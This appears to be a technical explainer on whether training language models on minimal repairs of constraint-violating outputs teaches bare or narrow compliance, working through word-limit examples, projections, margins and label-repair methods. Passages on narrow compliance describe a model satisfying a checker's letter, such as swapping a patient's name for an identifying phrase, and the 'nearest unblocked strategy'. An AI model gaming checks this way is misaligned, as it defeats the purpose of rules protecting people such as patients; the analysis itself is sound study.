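# Do Minimal Corrections Teach Models to Barely Comply with Constraints?

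## What is a repair target, and what counts as barely complying?

Users of language models often set constraints, which are conditions the output must meet, such as staying under 100 words, being in Spanish, or leaving out names. Models regularly break these constraints. Developers who catch a violation can discard the output, or they can repair it and retrain the model on the repaired version, hoping it will comply unaided next time. The repaired text that replaces the violating text in the training data is called the repair target.

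There are many ways to repair an output that violates a constraint. The smallest repair changes the output least. A script can often make it, and it preserves whatever the model already did well. But a model trained only on outputs moved just inside a limit may learn to stop just inside the limit, or may learn the fix only for the cases it was trained on. Bare compliance means either meeting a constraint with little or no room to spare, or meeting it only in the form used in training.

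### The repair loop

The model produces an output for a prompt. If a check detects a violation, a repairer (a script, another model or a person) supplies a compliant output. Training then makes the compliant output more probable for that prompt, and the loop can repeat with the updated model.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a recent and unusually pure version in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They wanted models to follow instructions about their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, such as using capitals or staying within a word limit. Their editor finds the earliest point where the reasoning breaks the instruction, keeps everything before it identical to the byte, and supplies a minimal replacement. The model then continues from the corrected text. If it breaks the instruction again, the editor makes another correction,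 up to ten times, after which the researchers discard the example. The corrected stretches average less than two tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and only those stretches serve as targets. In the offline variant, the researchers collect all the edits once, from the original model. In the online variant, they keep collecting edits as the model changes, so the repairs match its current mistakes.

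In their word-limit repair, a script stops the reasoning when it runs over the limit and forces the answer to begin. The repaired reasoning therefore sits at the boundary, the set of outputs that only just meet the constraint. The script also makes the model continue if the reasoning uses less than a fifth of its allowance.

A script cuts where it is programmed to, but a language model is a less dependable repairer, even with perfect information. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a draft's current word count, the required count and the exact change needed, and allowed eight revisions. On these exact-length tasks, which also required certain phrases to be kept, success rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to cut and add too little when asked to add, in both cases leaving the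 draft too short. So a developer who tells a model to make the smallest possible cut may get training data that is well inside the limit, and has to measure the repairs to find out.

### Three repairs of one answer

Take a 120-word answer to a prompt that allowed at most 100 words.

Someone could repair a 120-word text that has a 100-word limit by deleting exactly twenty words. The result is the nearest compliant output, meaning the one that changes the original least by some stated measure of distance. Its slack, or how far inside the boundary it lies, is zero.

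A developer could instead cut to 90 words. This is a margin target, where the developer picks a distance from the boundary in advance, here ten words, and places every repair at that distance.

An editor could instead rewrite the answer at whatever length reads best. The editor might drop an aside, merge two sentences, keep a caveat that a mechanical cut would have lost, and finish at 97 words or at 60. The slack in this human-chosen target is a by-product of the editor's judgement about the answer. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) describes training data of this kind, in which each record contains a prompt, an initial response, a critique and a revised response. People can also delegate part of the judgement. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant from a short list of written principles with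 no human labels for harms, so people set the standard but didn't apply it to each case.

An automatic check will usually rate all three repairs the same. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction following in many languages, uses this same example. Any answer within the limit scores 1, and a longer one scores $1 - 20R^2$ (never below zero), where $R$ is the overshoot as a fraction of the limit. The 120-word answer has $R = 0.2$ and scores 0.2, while a 101-word answer scores 0.998. The repairs at 100, 90 and 60 words all score 1, as would a three-word answer. *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (Baheti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) trained models as text editors using a similarly shaped satisfaction score, which is constant within a permitted range and falls outside it. Neither score rewards an answer for being further inside the limit, so if the three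 repairs teach different things, the difference has to come from the texts themselves.

### Nearest by what measure?

"Nearest" has a precise meaning in research on counterfactual explanations, which asks what smallest change to a case would have flipped a decision, such as a refused loan. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) writes it as follows. For a case $x$ that fails a test, so that $m(x) < 0.5$, the nearest passing case is

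$$\bar{x}^* = \arg\min_{\bar{x}} \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\bar{x}) \ge 0.5.$$

When the test score varies continuously, the passing case nearest to $x$ lies exactly on the boundary. A case that passes by a margin could be moved slightly closer to $x$ and still pass, so it is not the nearest.

Which counterfactual counts as nearest depends on how distance is measured. *GeCo* (2021), a system that computes counterfactual explanations, combines the number of features changed, the total change and the largest single change, because its designers preferred explanations that change only a few features. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists several other distances in use, including edit distance. A poor choice can give silly results. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* mentions a medical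 case in which the "nearest" passing patient differs in height by three metres.

Text has the same problem. If distance means the number of words changed, deleting any twenty of the 120 words gives an equally near repair, including cutting off the last twenty, perhaps in the middle of a sentence. If distance means change in meaning, the nearest repair may be an 88-word answer that rewords half the original to keep every claim. A developer could also look for the compliant answer that the model was most likely to write, which might be 75 words long with a different opening. Of these three measures, only the number of words changed reliably leads to an answer of exactly 100 words.

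A repair target's likelihood under the model matters because it affects how much training has to change the model. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can learn tokens that are already likely under it with very little change to its parameters, while unlikely tokens force updates that disturb its earlier behaviour. Consistent with this, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) reports that rewriting the training targets to resemble the model's own output before fine-tuning lowered training loss and reduced forgetting. An answer cut off mid-sentence is an awkward case because it is a tiny edit to the text but very improbable as model output.

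Even the boundary between complying and failing depends on how words are counted. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) splits the text at spaces and includes headings and formatting marks in the count. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses a language-processing library and leaves out punctuation. A dash with a space on each side counts as a word only under the first rule, so an answer trimmed to exactly 100 words for one checker can fail another, while the 90-word version would still pass with a few such dashes.

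### What retraining does with a repair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each method uses repairs differently.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to a target output $y$ for a prompt $x$, by lowering the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The 100-word limit appears in this loss only as part of the prompt. Each example gives the model one text to imitate, so anything it learns about limits must come from many such examples. Developers can apply the loss to the whole repaired answer or, as Yakovleva and colleagues do, only to the part that the editor changed.

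A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt, one of them marked as better, and training on it widens the gap in probability between the two. The repair loop produces such pairs without extra work, because the violating output can serve as the worse one. Yakovleva and colleagues describe this version of their method but don't test it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead takes existing pairs and adds a word limit that falls between the lengths of the two answers. If the longer answer was preferred, it now breaks the limit and becomes the worse one.

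Reinforcement learning needs no repair target. The model writes several answers, a checker or a learned judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the loss as $-A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, averaged over the model's own outputs, where the advantage $A$ is the reward of an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. With a pass-or-fail check on length, answers of 100 and 60 words have the same advantage if both pass.

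All three methods move the model away from what it was, and KL divergence measures how far. For an original model $\pi_0$ and a retrained model $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose a model keeps to the limit in half its answers before training and in 90% afterwards. If we consider only whether an answer complies, the KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. If training raises compliance to 99%, the divergence is about 1.61, so the last nine percentage points add more divergence than the first forty. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, and Yakovleva and colleagues apply one to the text that the model writes after each edit.

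"Minimal" can also mean a small change to the model rather than a small edit to the text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can end up far away, depending on its targets. In a toy task with handwritten digits, where several labels counted as correct, they worked out which correct labels required the least change to the model and used them for supervised fine-tuning. That model forgot less of its earlier training than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of target can matter more than the choice of method.

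### Ways of barely complying

The phrase can describe three different failings, and a model may have one without the others.

The mildest form of barely complying is low slack on familiar prompts, where the model stays within the limit but uses nearly all of it. We can measure this by looking at the full distribution of gaps between the limit and each answer's length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gap as a signed fraction of the limit, so with a 100-word limit, a 120-word answer scores +0.20, a 100-word answer scores 0, and a 90-word answer scores −0.10. The paper warns against averaging these scores because overshoots and undershoots cancel.

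Even before any training on repairs, current models differ considerably in how much slack they leave under a word limit. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, put 28 contested questions to eight models with a cap of 100 words. Grok 4 averaged 63 words and Kimi K3 averaged 96, with the rest in between. Low slack in a retrained model is therefore weak evidence that the repairs caused it, unless the same model left more slack before the training or leaves more after training on a different kind of repair. Low slack isn't always a fault either, because someone who asks for at most 100 words may well want close to 100. Models seem to treat the cap partly as a request for that length, since all eight wrote more under a cap of 1,000 words than with no cap.

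Low slack becomes a problem when it leads to violations near the boundary. If the limit is 100 words, a model whose answers centre on 100 and vary by a few will often exceed it. Zhang and colleagues found that models cannot accurately count the words they have written, so some variation is likely. The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of answers over the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo went over in 49% of cases, though the limits were tight. Each was set to the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given when they had no limit. The violation rate should be reported with the size of each overshoot, since an answer of 102 words suggests a near miss and one of 180 suggests that the instruction had no effect.

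Averages mislead here as well. If half of a model's answers are 80 words long and half are 110, the mean of 95 is within the limit even though half the answers exceed it. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object to training methods that impose constraints only on average for much the same reason, and they judge their own method by its worst violations.

The remaining failing is narrow compliance, in which a model obeys the letter of the constraint it trained on but fails at related ones. For example, it might keep to "at most 100 words" but ignore "at most five sentences", or avoid a banned phrase but use a synonym. Writers on AI alignment use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for a system that is barred from one action and takes the most similar one still available. Narrow compliance doesn't depend on how close the model comes to a limit. A model that always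 writes 60 words is well under the 100-word limit but could still fail at related constraints.

Detecting it requires out-of-distribution testing, on cases that differ from the training cases in a known way. Yakovleva and colleagues test on three kinds of cases, each further from the training data: new prompts much like the training prompts, prompts from another source with the same instructions, and instructions the model never trained on, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. They report how often the model complies, which doesn't measure slack.

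Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, test smaller steps away from the training constraints. In one experiment they train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and test on limits of 1 to 20. In another they leave a whole category out of training, such as every constraint on length. They also wrote 58 new constraints, on which the model Tülu 3 8B scored 28.9, against 82.4 on an older, widely used set. Part of that gap may be due to difficulty, because they deliberately chose hard constraints for the new set. A low score on unfamiliar constraints is evidence of narrow learning when the same training raised the score on familiar constraints but barely changed the score on unfamiliar ones.

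## What should a model learn, in theory, from outputs moved just inside the limit?

Training on the same set of trimmed answers can produce a model that never breaks the limit or one that breaks it in nearly half of its answers. The result depends on what the model learns from the examples under a given training method and how accurately it can apply that. We can work through the possibilities with numbers, using a word limit as a simple example.

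### Projecting an answer and projecting a model

Replacing an output with the nearest compliant one is what mathematicians call a projection. If $y$ is the violating output, $C$ is the set of compliant outputs and $d$ measures distance, the repair is

$$P_C(y) = \arg\min_{z \in C} d(y, z).$$

If we look only at length, every answer over 100 words projects to 100, and every shorter answer projects to itself. The choice of distance matters for images as much as for text. In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) correct image generators while they run, and note that the nearest permitted image may not match the nearest permitted point in the generator's compressed representation.

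They also use a softer repair, which trades the size of the violation against the size of the change. For a 120-word answer, one version would choose the length $z$ that minimises

$$\max(0,\, z - 100) + \frac{(z - 120)^2}{2c},$$

where a larger $c$ makes changes cheaper. With $c = 10$ the best length is 110, which still breaks the limit. With $c = 20$ it is 100, and it stays at 100 however large $c$ becomes, because the penalty has already reached zero. A repairer that pays only for violations and changes never leaves any slack.

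Retraining changes the probabilities of many possible answers at once, so we also need a projection for distributions. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, choose the distribution $q$ that is closest to $p$ in KL divergence while keeping the average of some feature $\phi$ within a bound $b$:

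$$q^* = \arg\min_{q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(y)] \le b.$$

The solution is $q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$, with $\lambda$ just large enough to meet the bound. The new distribution comes first in this KL divergence. If the original came first, every model that never violates the constraint would be infinitely far away, so none would count as nearest.

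A bound on the average is weak because individual outputs can still violate it. Ganchev and colleagues give the example of a program that labels parts of speech and must find at least one verb per sentence on average. It can still label some sentences as having none. Similarly, suppose a model has a 100-word limit and its answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 20. The closest distribution with a mean of 100 is also normal with the same standard deviation, so half of its answers are still over the limit.

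If every answer has to comply, the closest distribution to the original removes the violating answers and scales up the rest, keeping their relative probabilities, as Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) show in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. For lengths, this gives a truncated normal distribution, a case that *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) also covers. Its average is 89.5 words, so the typical answer is about ten words shorter than the limit requires.

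Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling answers from a model and discarding the ones that fail produces the compliant distribution nearest to the original model in KL divergence. A developer who trains on the remaining answers therefore trains towards that distribution, whereas one who trims each violation to 100 words trains towards a different one.

We can measure how far apart the two aims are. Khalifa and colleagues use an identity that holds for any compliant distribution $r$:

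$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, q^*) + \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\Vert\, p).$$

If we round lengths to whole words, the distribution left after discarding has a divergence of about 1.8 from the original, and the trimmed distribution has one of about 3.6. The original model writes exactly 100 words around 1% of the time, while over 80% of the trimmed answers have that length. So although trimming makes the smallest edit to each text, it requires about twice as large a shift in the model's lengths as discarding does, not counting any awkward endings. But discarding wastes 84% of the drafts, and would leave nothing to train on if the model never complied.

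Good targets don't guarantee a compliant model either. Ganchev and colleagues warn that a model fitted to projected targets may still violate the constraint on new data, so they sometimes project again when the model makes predictions. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) corrects outputs only at prediction time. As the model writes a program, the method looks for a distribution that is close to the model's own proposal but has a smaller penalty for violations. On one set of C++ problems, the share of working programs rose from 34.1% to 65.2%. The method doesn't change the underlying model, so the next program would need the same correction.

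### The word limit worked through

The drafts described earlier have a mean length of 120 words and a standard deviation of 20, so 84% of them exceed the 100-word limit. Cutting those drafts to the limit makes 84% of the training targets exactly 100 words long. The other 16% keep their original lengths.

A learner that copied this distribution perfectly would never break the limit and would have zero slack 84% of the time. Standard language-model training aims at such copying. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that minimising cross-entropy, the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over the data, reproduces the frequencies in the training data if the model can set its probabilities freely in each context. Thrampoulidis (2024) shows in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that, under certain conditions on the data, training moves the probabilities of tokens that follow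 a context towards their observed frequencies and the probabilities of those that never follow it towards zero. The trimmed answers never continue past word 100, so a perfect copier would also stop by then.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on context. The model can use what it has learned only if it recognises that it has reached word 100, which is difficult because it counts poorly. Thrampoulidis analyses models whose representation of the context is fixed, so we can't infer from the result whether a real model would learn to count.

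Suppose a learner predicts the average length of its targets, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 words. The trimmed targets average 98.3 words, because the shorter drafts pull the average below 100. The learner's output therefore breaks the limit when it overshoots by more than 1.7 words, which happens about 37% of the time. If the developer instead cuts every answer over 90 words to 90, the average falls to 89.4 and violations fall to about 1.7%.

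That second rule also shortens drafts of 91 to 100 words, which were already within the limit. A repair loop would shorten only the drafts over 100 words. The average would then be 89.9 words and the violation rate about 2.2%, so the difference is small.

A language model might instead pick a target length from the training distribution and then miss it by the same random error. The table compares this learner with the one that aims at the average.

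| Training answers | Average length | Violations when aiming at the average | Violations when copying the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts, cut to 100 if longer | 98.3 | 37% | 44% |
| Only the repaired drafts, all at 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Only the drafts that passed unaided | 89.5 | 1.8% | 13% |
| All drafts, cut to 90 if longer | 89.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Training only on the repairs is worse than including the drafts that already complied, because only those drafts have any slack in the trimmed data. The last two rows have almost the same average length but very different violation rates for the learner that copies the spread. Many of the drafts that already complied are just under 100 words, and a small error puts those over the limit.

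### How much margin, and at what cost?

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose the model aims $m$ words below the limit and its error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. It breaks the limit when the error exceeds $m$, which has probability $1 - \Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to an acceptable violation rate $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

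$$m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

If a model's error is 5 words, it needs a margin of 8.2 words for a violation rate of 5%, 11.6 words for 1% and 15.5 words for 0.1%. A target at the limit has $m = 0$, so the model violates the limit 50% of the time, whatever the size of its error. A more accurate model can use a smaller margin. If the error falls to 2 words, a margin of 4.7 words is enough for a 1% rate.

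If $U(n)$ is the usefulness of a good $n$-word answer, a margin of $m$ words below a 100-word limit loses $U(100) - U(100-m)$. If every word were equally valuable, the margin needed for a 1% violation rate would lose 11.6% of the answer's usefulness. The real loss is probably smaller for most answers, since a decent editor cuts the least valuable words first, but it could be much larger for an answer that needs 98 words to include an important caveat. The margin also shortens answers that would have complied anyway. Whether it is worth having depends on how bad a violation is, which a reinforcement learning reward has to specify explicitly.

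In some applications, the margin adds very little cost. In *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to choose settings for electricity grids. They tightened the limits when they generated the training solutions and tested the networks against the original limits. Every solution in their tests complied, at a cost within 0.19% of the optimum. But they also worked out how large a network they needed for its worst-case error to fit inside the margin, and they added training on difficult cases. Nobody can currently give such a worst-case error for a language model's word count.

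The formula also assumes that errors are independent of which output the system chooses. This assumption can fail badly. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies optimisers that search for the decision with the lowest objective value among those that a learned model of a constraint accepts. A margin that covered the model's error on about 90% of random inputs covered it on as few as 17% of the decisions that the optimiser returned.

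The paper explains the failure with a small example. A decision is a point $(u, v)$ in the unit square, and the true constraint is $u + v \le 1$. The learned constraint is $v \le 1$, which ignores $u$, so its error is $u$. For random points, a margin of 0.9 covers the error 90% of the time. But if the objective favours large $u$, the optimiser picks a point where $u = 1$, which violates the true constraint under any margin below 1. The accepted point that scores best on the objective is often the one where the learned constraint has the largest error.

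Something similar could happen with word counts. A system that writes several drafts and keeps the longest one it estimates to be under 100 words will tend to select drafts it has undercounted. A margin based on its average counting error would then be too small.

### Where the loss stops pushing

So far we have assumed that the model is trained only to match its targets. Other losses can keep changing a model even after it complies. To compare them, let $s$ be the slack, the number of words by which an answer falls below the limit. With a 100-word limit, a 90-word answer has $s = 10$ and a 105-word answer has $s = -5$.

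Squared error, $(s - s_0)^2$, is smallest when an answer's slack, $s$, equals the target's slack, $s_0$. A target on the boundary has $s_0 = 0$, so training moves answers that break the limit only as far as the limit. It also pulls answers with more slack back toward the limit. If the limit is 100 words, a 60-word answer receives the same penalty as a 140-word one.

Hinge loss, $\max(0, k - s)$, falls to zero once the slack $s$ reaches a chosen margin $k$. With a 100-word limit and $k = 10$, training shortens a 95-word answer to 90 words and then stops. It never lengthens a 60-word answer.

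Logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, keeps falling as the slack $s$ grows and never reaches zero, so it always pushes towards more slack, but the push fades quickly. If training adjusts $s$ directly with a step size of 1, starting from the limit, it takes about 150 steps to reach 5 words of slack and about 22,000 to reach 10.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. When a perfect separation exists, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, so the weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Their direction converges to the one whose dividing line leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. The weights of an image-recognition network trained for 4,000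 passes through the data showed the same slow growth. Its validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 passes to 8.9% at the end, partly after the training loss was already tiny.

Language models train on the closely related cross-entropy loss, which does not push them to keep adding slack because it measures only how probable the target text is, whatever its slack. If the target has 100 words, more training makes the model more certain about stopping at 100. Training pushes a model towards a wider gap only if there is something to push it away from, such as a violating output marked as worse. This is one reason to expect preference pairs to behave differently.

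### A small change to the weights

The passive-aggressive algorithm makes a minimal correction of another kind. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, designed it for classifiers that see one example at a time. The classifier has weights $w$ and gives an example $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, whose sign should match the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. If $y(w \cdot x)$ is at least 1, the algorithm does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the weights that brings this value up to 1:

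$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\ell}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,y\,x, \qquad \ell = 1 - y(w \cdot x).$$

This is also a projection, but in the space of weights. Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ has the label $+1$ and a score of $-0.5$. Then $\ell = 1.5$ and $\lVert x \rVert^2 = 25$, so the update adds $(0.18, 0.24)$ to the weights and the score rises to 1. The smallest correction to the output would have stopped at a score of 0, where the classification flips. The algorithm goes further because its designers want answers to be correct by a margin. A developer can therefore require a margin in the output and still make the smallest change to the weights that achieves it.

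The update also changes the scores of examples that weren't used to compute it. A similar input, $(4, 3)$, gains 1.44, almost as much as the corrected example, while $(4, -3)$ gains nothing. How far a correction spreads depends on which inputs the model represents as similar, so it can't be predicted from the size of the edit alone. The spread can also do harm. Crammer and colleagues warn that one mislabelled example can cause several later mistakes, and they offer versions of the update that limit the size of each step. A careless repair, such as an answer cut off before its main point, could do similar damage.

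In neural networks, the size of the weight change is also a poor predictor of how much earlier behaviour survives. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, the KL divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. A developer who wants to preserve old abilities should therefore monitor the model's output distribution rather than its weights.

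### A limit without a reason

Even if the training works perfectly and the model learns exactly where the limit lies, it could still have learned very little about the constraint. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well.

The best case for minimal repairs starts with their precision. In the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues study, the examples closest to the dividing line determine where it ends up, and the rest have no lasting influence. If a model sees a failing answer of 101 words and a passing one of 100, it can place the limit exactly. If all the passing answers have 90 words, the widest-gap rule puts the limit halfway between 90 and 101, at 95.5, which is too strict. (The proof covers plain gradient descent, and the researchers show that Adam, a popular alternative, can settle on a different line.)

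Minimal repairs also make it clearer which change fixed a violation. If the failing and passing texts differ in only one phrase, that phrase must have made the difference. A full rewrite may change the answer's tone, order and claims, so a learner cannot easily tell which change fixed the violation. For an arbitrary rule, such as a 100-word limit on a form field, the model only has to learn where the limit is. Minimal repairs are then close to ideal teaching material, provided the model can count well enough to use them.

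Most constraints have reasons, though. A 100-word limit might exist because a screen has little space, because readers have little time, or because an exam board set it. These reasons call for different writing. Long words take up space on a small screen, and a dense paragraph is slow to read even at 100 words, but the exam board may only care about the count. An answer trimmed to exactly 100 words is compatible with all three reasons, so a model can't learn from it which one applies.

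Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. For two explanations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and a set of repairs $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

If both explanations predict the same repairs, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the repairs don't change the odds, however many there are. The model's behavior in new situations then depends on its earlier training and the biases of the learning algorithm. Margin targets don't solve this, because an answer trimmed to 90 words also gives no information about the reason for the limit. A model with good prior knowledge might still infer the reason correctly, especially if the prompt mentions it.

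In the worst case, minimal repairs are evidence for the wrong interpretation of a rule. For example, a rule might ban naming patients and be enforced by a script that looks for names. The smallest repair might replace a name with "the mayor's wife", which passes the check but still identifies her. Someone who understood that the rule protects privacy might write this, say, 5% of the time, while someone who thought it only banned names might write it 50% of the time. Each such repair would then multiply the odds of the narrow interpretation over the privacy interpretation by ten, and three independent repairs would multiply them by a thousand. A learner that adopted the narrow interpretation would be drawing a reasonable inference from its examples.

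## What happens when training labels are moved to the nearest permitted value?

Researchers in other areas of machine learning trained models on minimally repaired targets long before language models became common. Their targets are labels, either categories or numbers, so a solver can compute the nearest permitted labels exactly. Many of the constraints apply to a whole dataset at once. If a classifier must use every category equally often, for example, the repair changes only some of the labels.

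### Repair, retrain, repeat

Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, introduced a method called Moving Targets, which alternates between a solver that enforces the constraint and an ordinary model trained without it. The model first trains on the true labels $y^*$ and produces predictions $y$. If the predictions break the constraint, the solver chooses new labels

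$$z = \arg\min_{z \in C}\; L(z, y^*) + \frac{1}{\alpha} L(z, y),$$

where $C$ contains the permitted sets of labels and $L$ is a loss that measures distance. The first term keeps the new labels close to the truth and the second keeps them close to what the model already predicts. A large $\alpha$ favours the truth and a small one favours the predictions. If the predictions already comply, the solver uses a different rule:

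$$z = \arg\min_{z \in C}\; L(z, y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(z, y) \le \beta.$$

This moves the labels as close to the truth as possible while keeping them within $\beta$ of the predictions. In the classification tasks, $L$ is the share of labels that differ, so $\beta = 0.1$ lets the solver change at most a tenth of them. The model then retrains on $z$ and the cycle repeats, for 15 rounds in the experiments.

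Neither formula rewards slack, and the second can remove it. Suppose the labels are answer lengths, the limit is 100 words, and the model predicts 90 for an answer labelled 120. With squared error, the second formula sets the new target at 95 words if $\beta = 25$ and at 100 words if $\beta = 100$. The model was already safely within the limit, but the method pulls it closer to the limit because the original label lies beyond it.

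If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both infinite, the solver moves the true labels to the nearest permitted ones and the model trains on those. Detassis and colleagues also tested this version, which is the closest match to training a language model on the nearest compliant outputs.

The experiments used seven public datasets. In five of them, no class could exceed an equal share by more than 5%. The other two, on incomes and crime rates, had a fairness constraint that limited a measure of the gaps between racial groups' predictions to at most 20% of its value in the training data. The table gives results for a small neural network on its training data, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for Moving Targets. Scores are accuracies, except for crime, where they are the share of variation explained. A violation of 0 means the constraint was met on average, and 1+ is the top of a capped scale.

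| Dataset | Constraint | Score with no repair | Labels repaired once: score, violation | Moving Targets: score, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Equal classes | 0.970 | 0.96, 0.07 | 0.997, 0 |
| Red wine | Equal classes | 0.709 | 0.480, 1+ | 0.506, 0 |
| White wine | Equal classes | 0.644 | 0.47, 1+ | 0.439, 0 |
| Shuttle | Equal classes | 0.999 | 0.5, 1+ | 0.375, 0.6 |
| Dota2 | Equal classes | 0.686 | 0.689, 0 | 0.66, 1+ |
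| Adult (income) | Fairness | 0.867 | 0.865, 0 | 0.841, 0.1 |
| Crime | Fairness | 0.56 | 0.484, 0 | 0.48, 0 |

Repairing the labels once left the network far outside the limit on both wine datasets and on shuttle, even though the repaired labels complied. Repeated repairs brought it within the limit on the wine datasets. On shuttle, no type of model complied on average at any setting. On Dota2, the network broke the constraint at the settings in the table but met it when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The Dota2 results varied so much between splits of the data that the comparison means little.

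On the crime data, a rival method that adjusts the penalty for violations during training did better than Moving Targets. It explained 58% of the variation, compared with 48% for Moving Targets, and its average violation was zero. But it failed to meet the constraint on the other six datasets.

### Why permitted labels lead to violations

A model that counts badly can overshoot targets placed at the limit, and so can one that is too simple to fit its labels.

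Suppose a model fits a straight line to predict answer length from one feature of the prompt. Three prompts have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, and true lengths of 120, 110 and 70 words. If the limit is 100 words, the nearest permitted lengths are 100, 100 and 70. The best-fitting line through these predicts 105, 90 and 75, so the first prediction exceeds the limit even though none of the labels did. If the developer instead caps the labels at 90, the line predicts about 93, 83 and 73, all within the limit.

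In this example, Moving Targets never reaches a straight line that satisfies the constraint, although many exist. With squared error and $\alpha = 1$, the first prediction settles at 104.3 words. With $\alpha = 1/9$, which gives the predictions nine times as much weight as the truth, it settles at 101.0. Each round resets the first label to exactly 100, and the line overshoots it again.

The shuttle data's classes are so unequal that the nearest balanced labels agree with the true ones only 36% of the time. Every changed label counts equally, so many different sets of changes are equally small, and the solver does not favour those that follow a learnable pattern. This probably explains much of the failure of one-off repairs. The second term in the Moving Targets formula helps by favouring changes that match the model's existing predictions.

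A more flexible model can copy the repaired labels but may not generalize. Detassis and colleagues trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) once on the nearest permitted labels, with no limit on the depth of each tree. It complied on the training data, but its unfairness measure was 4.2 times as high on new income data. For the neural network trained with Moving Targets, the ratio was 1.6.

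### Converging to the wrong side

K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Iterative Supervised Learning for Regression with Constraints*, changed the first formula so that they could prove the process settles down. They mix the true labels and the predictions first, then find the nearest permitted labels to the mixture:

$$z = \arg\min_{z \in C}\; L\big(z,\; (1-\alpha)y^* + \alpha y\big).$$

Here a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the predictions. With squared error, the method is equivalent to Moving Targets with a different scale for $\alpha$.

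The proof compares two possible sets of predictions. Mixing each with the same true labels multiplies the distance between them by $\alpha$. With squared error, neither moving to the nearest permitted labels nor fitting the model can increase that distance. So if $\alpha < 1$, every round brings the two closer, and all starting points lead to the same result. For absolute error, the proof requires $\alpha < 0.25$. It also assumes that $\beta$ is very small and that the permitted labels and the model's possible outputs each form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

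But the process can converge to predictions that break the constraint. The straight-line example meets all the conditions of the proof and still ends at 104.3 words. In their experiments, K. C. and Lee set the limit on their unfairness measure at 0.20 of its value in the training data, and every average they report, across three datasets and three losses, is above that limit. On the crime data with squared error, the trained models' averages fell from 0.262 to 0.237 to 0.216 as the weight on the predictions rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, while the share of variation explained fell from 0.550 to 0.368.

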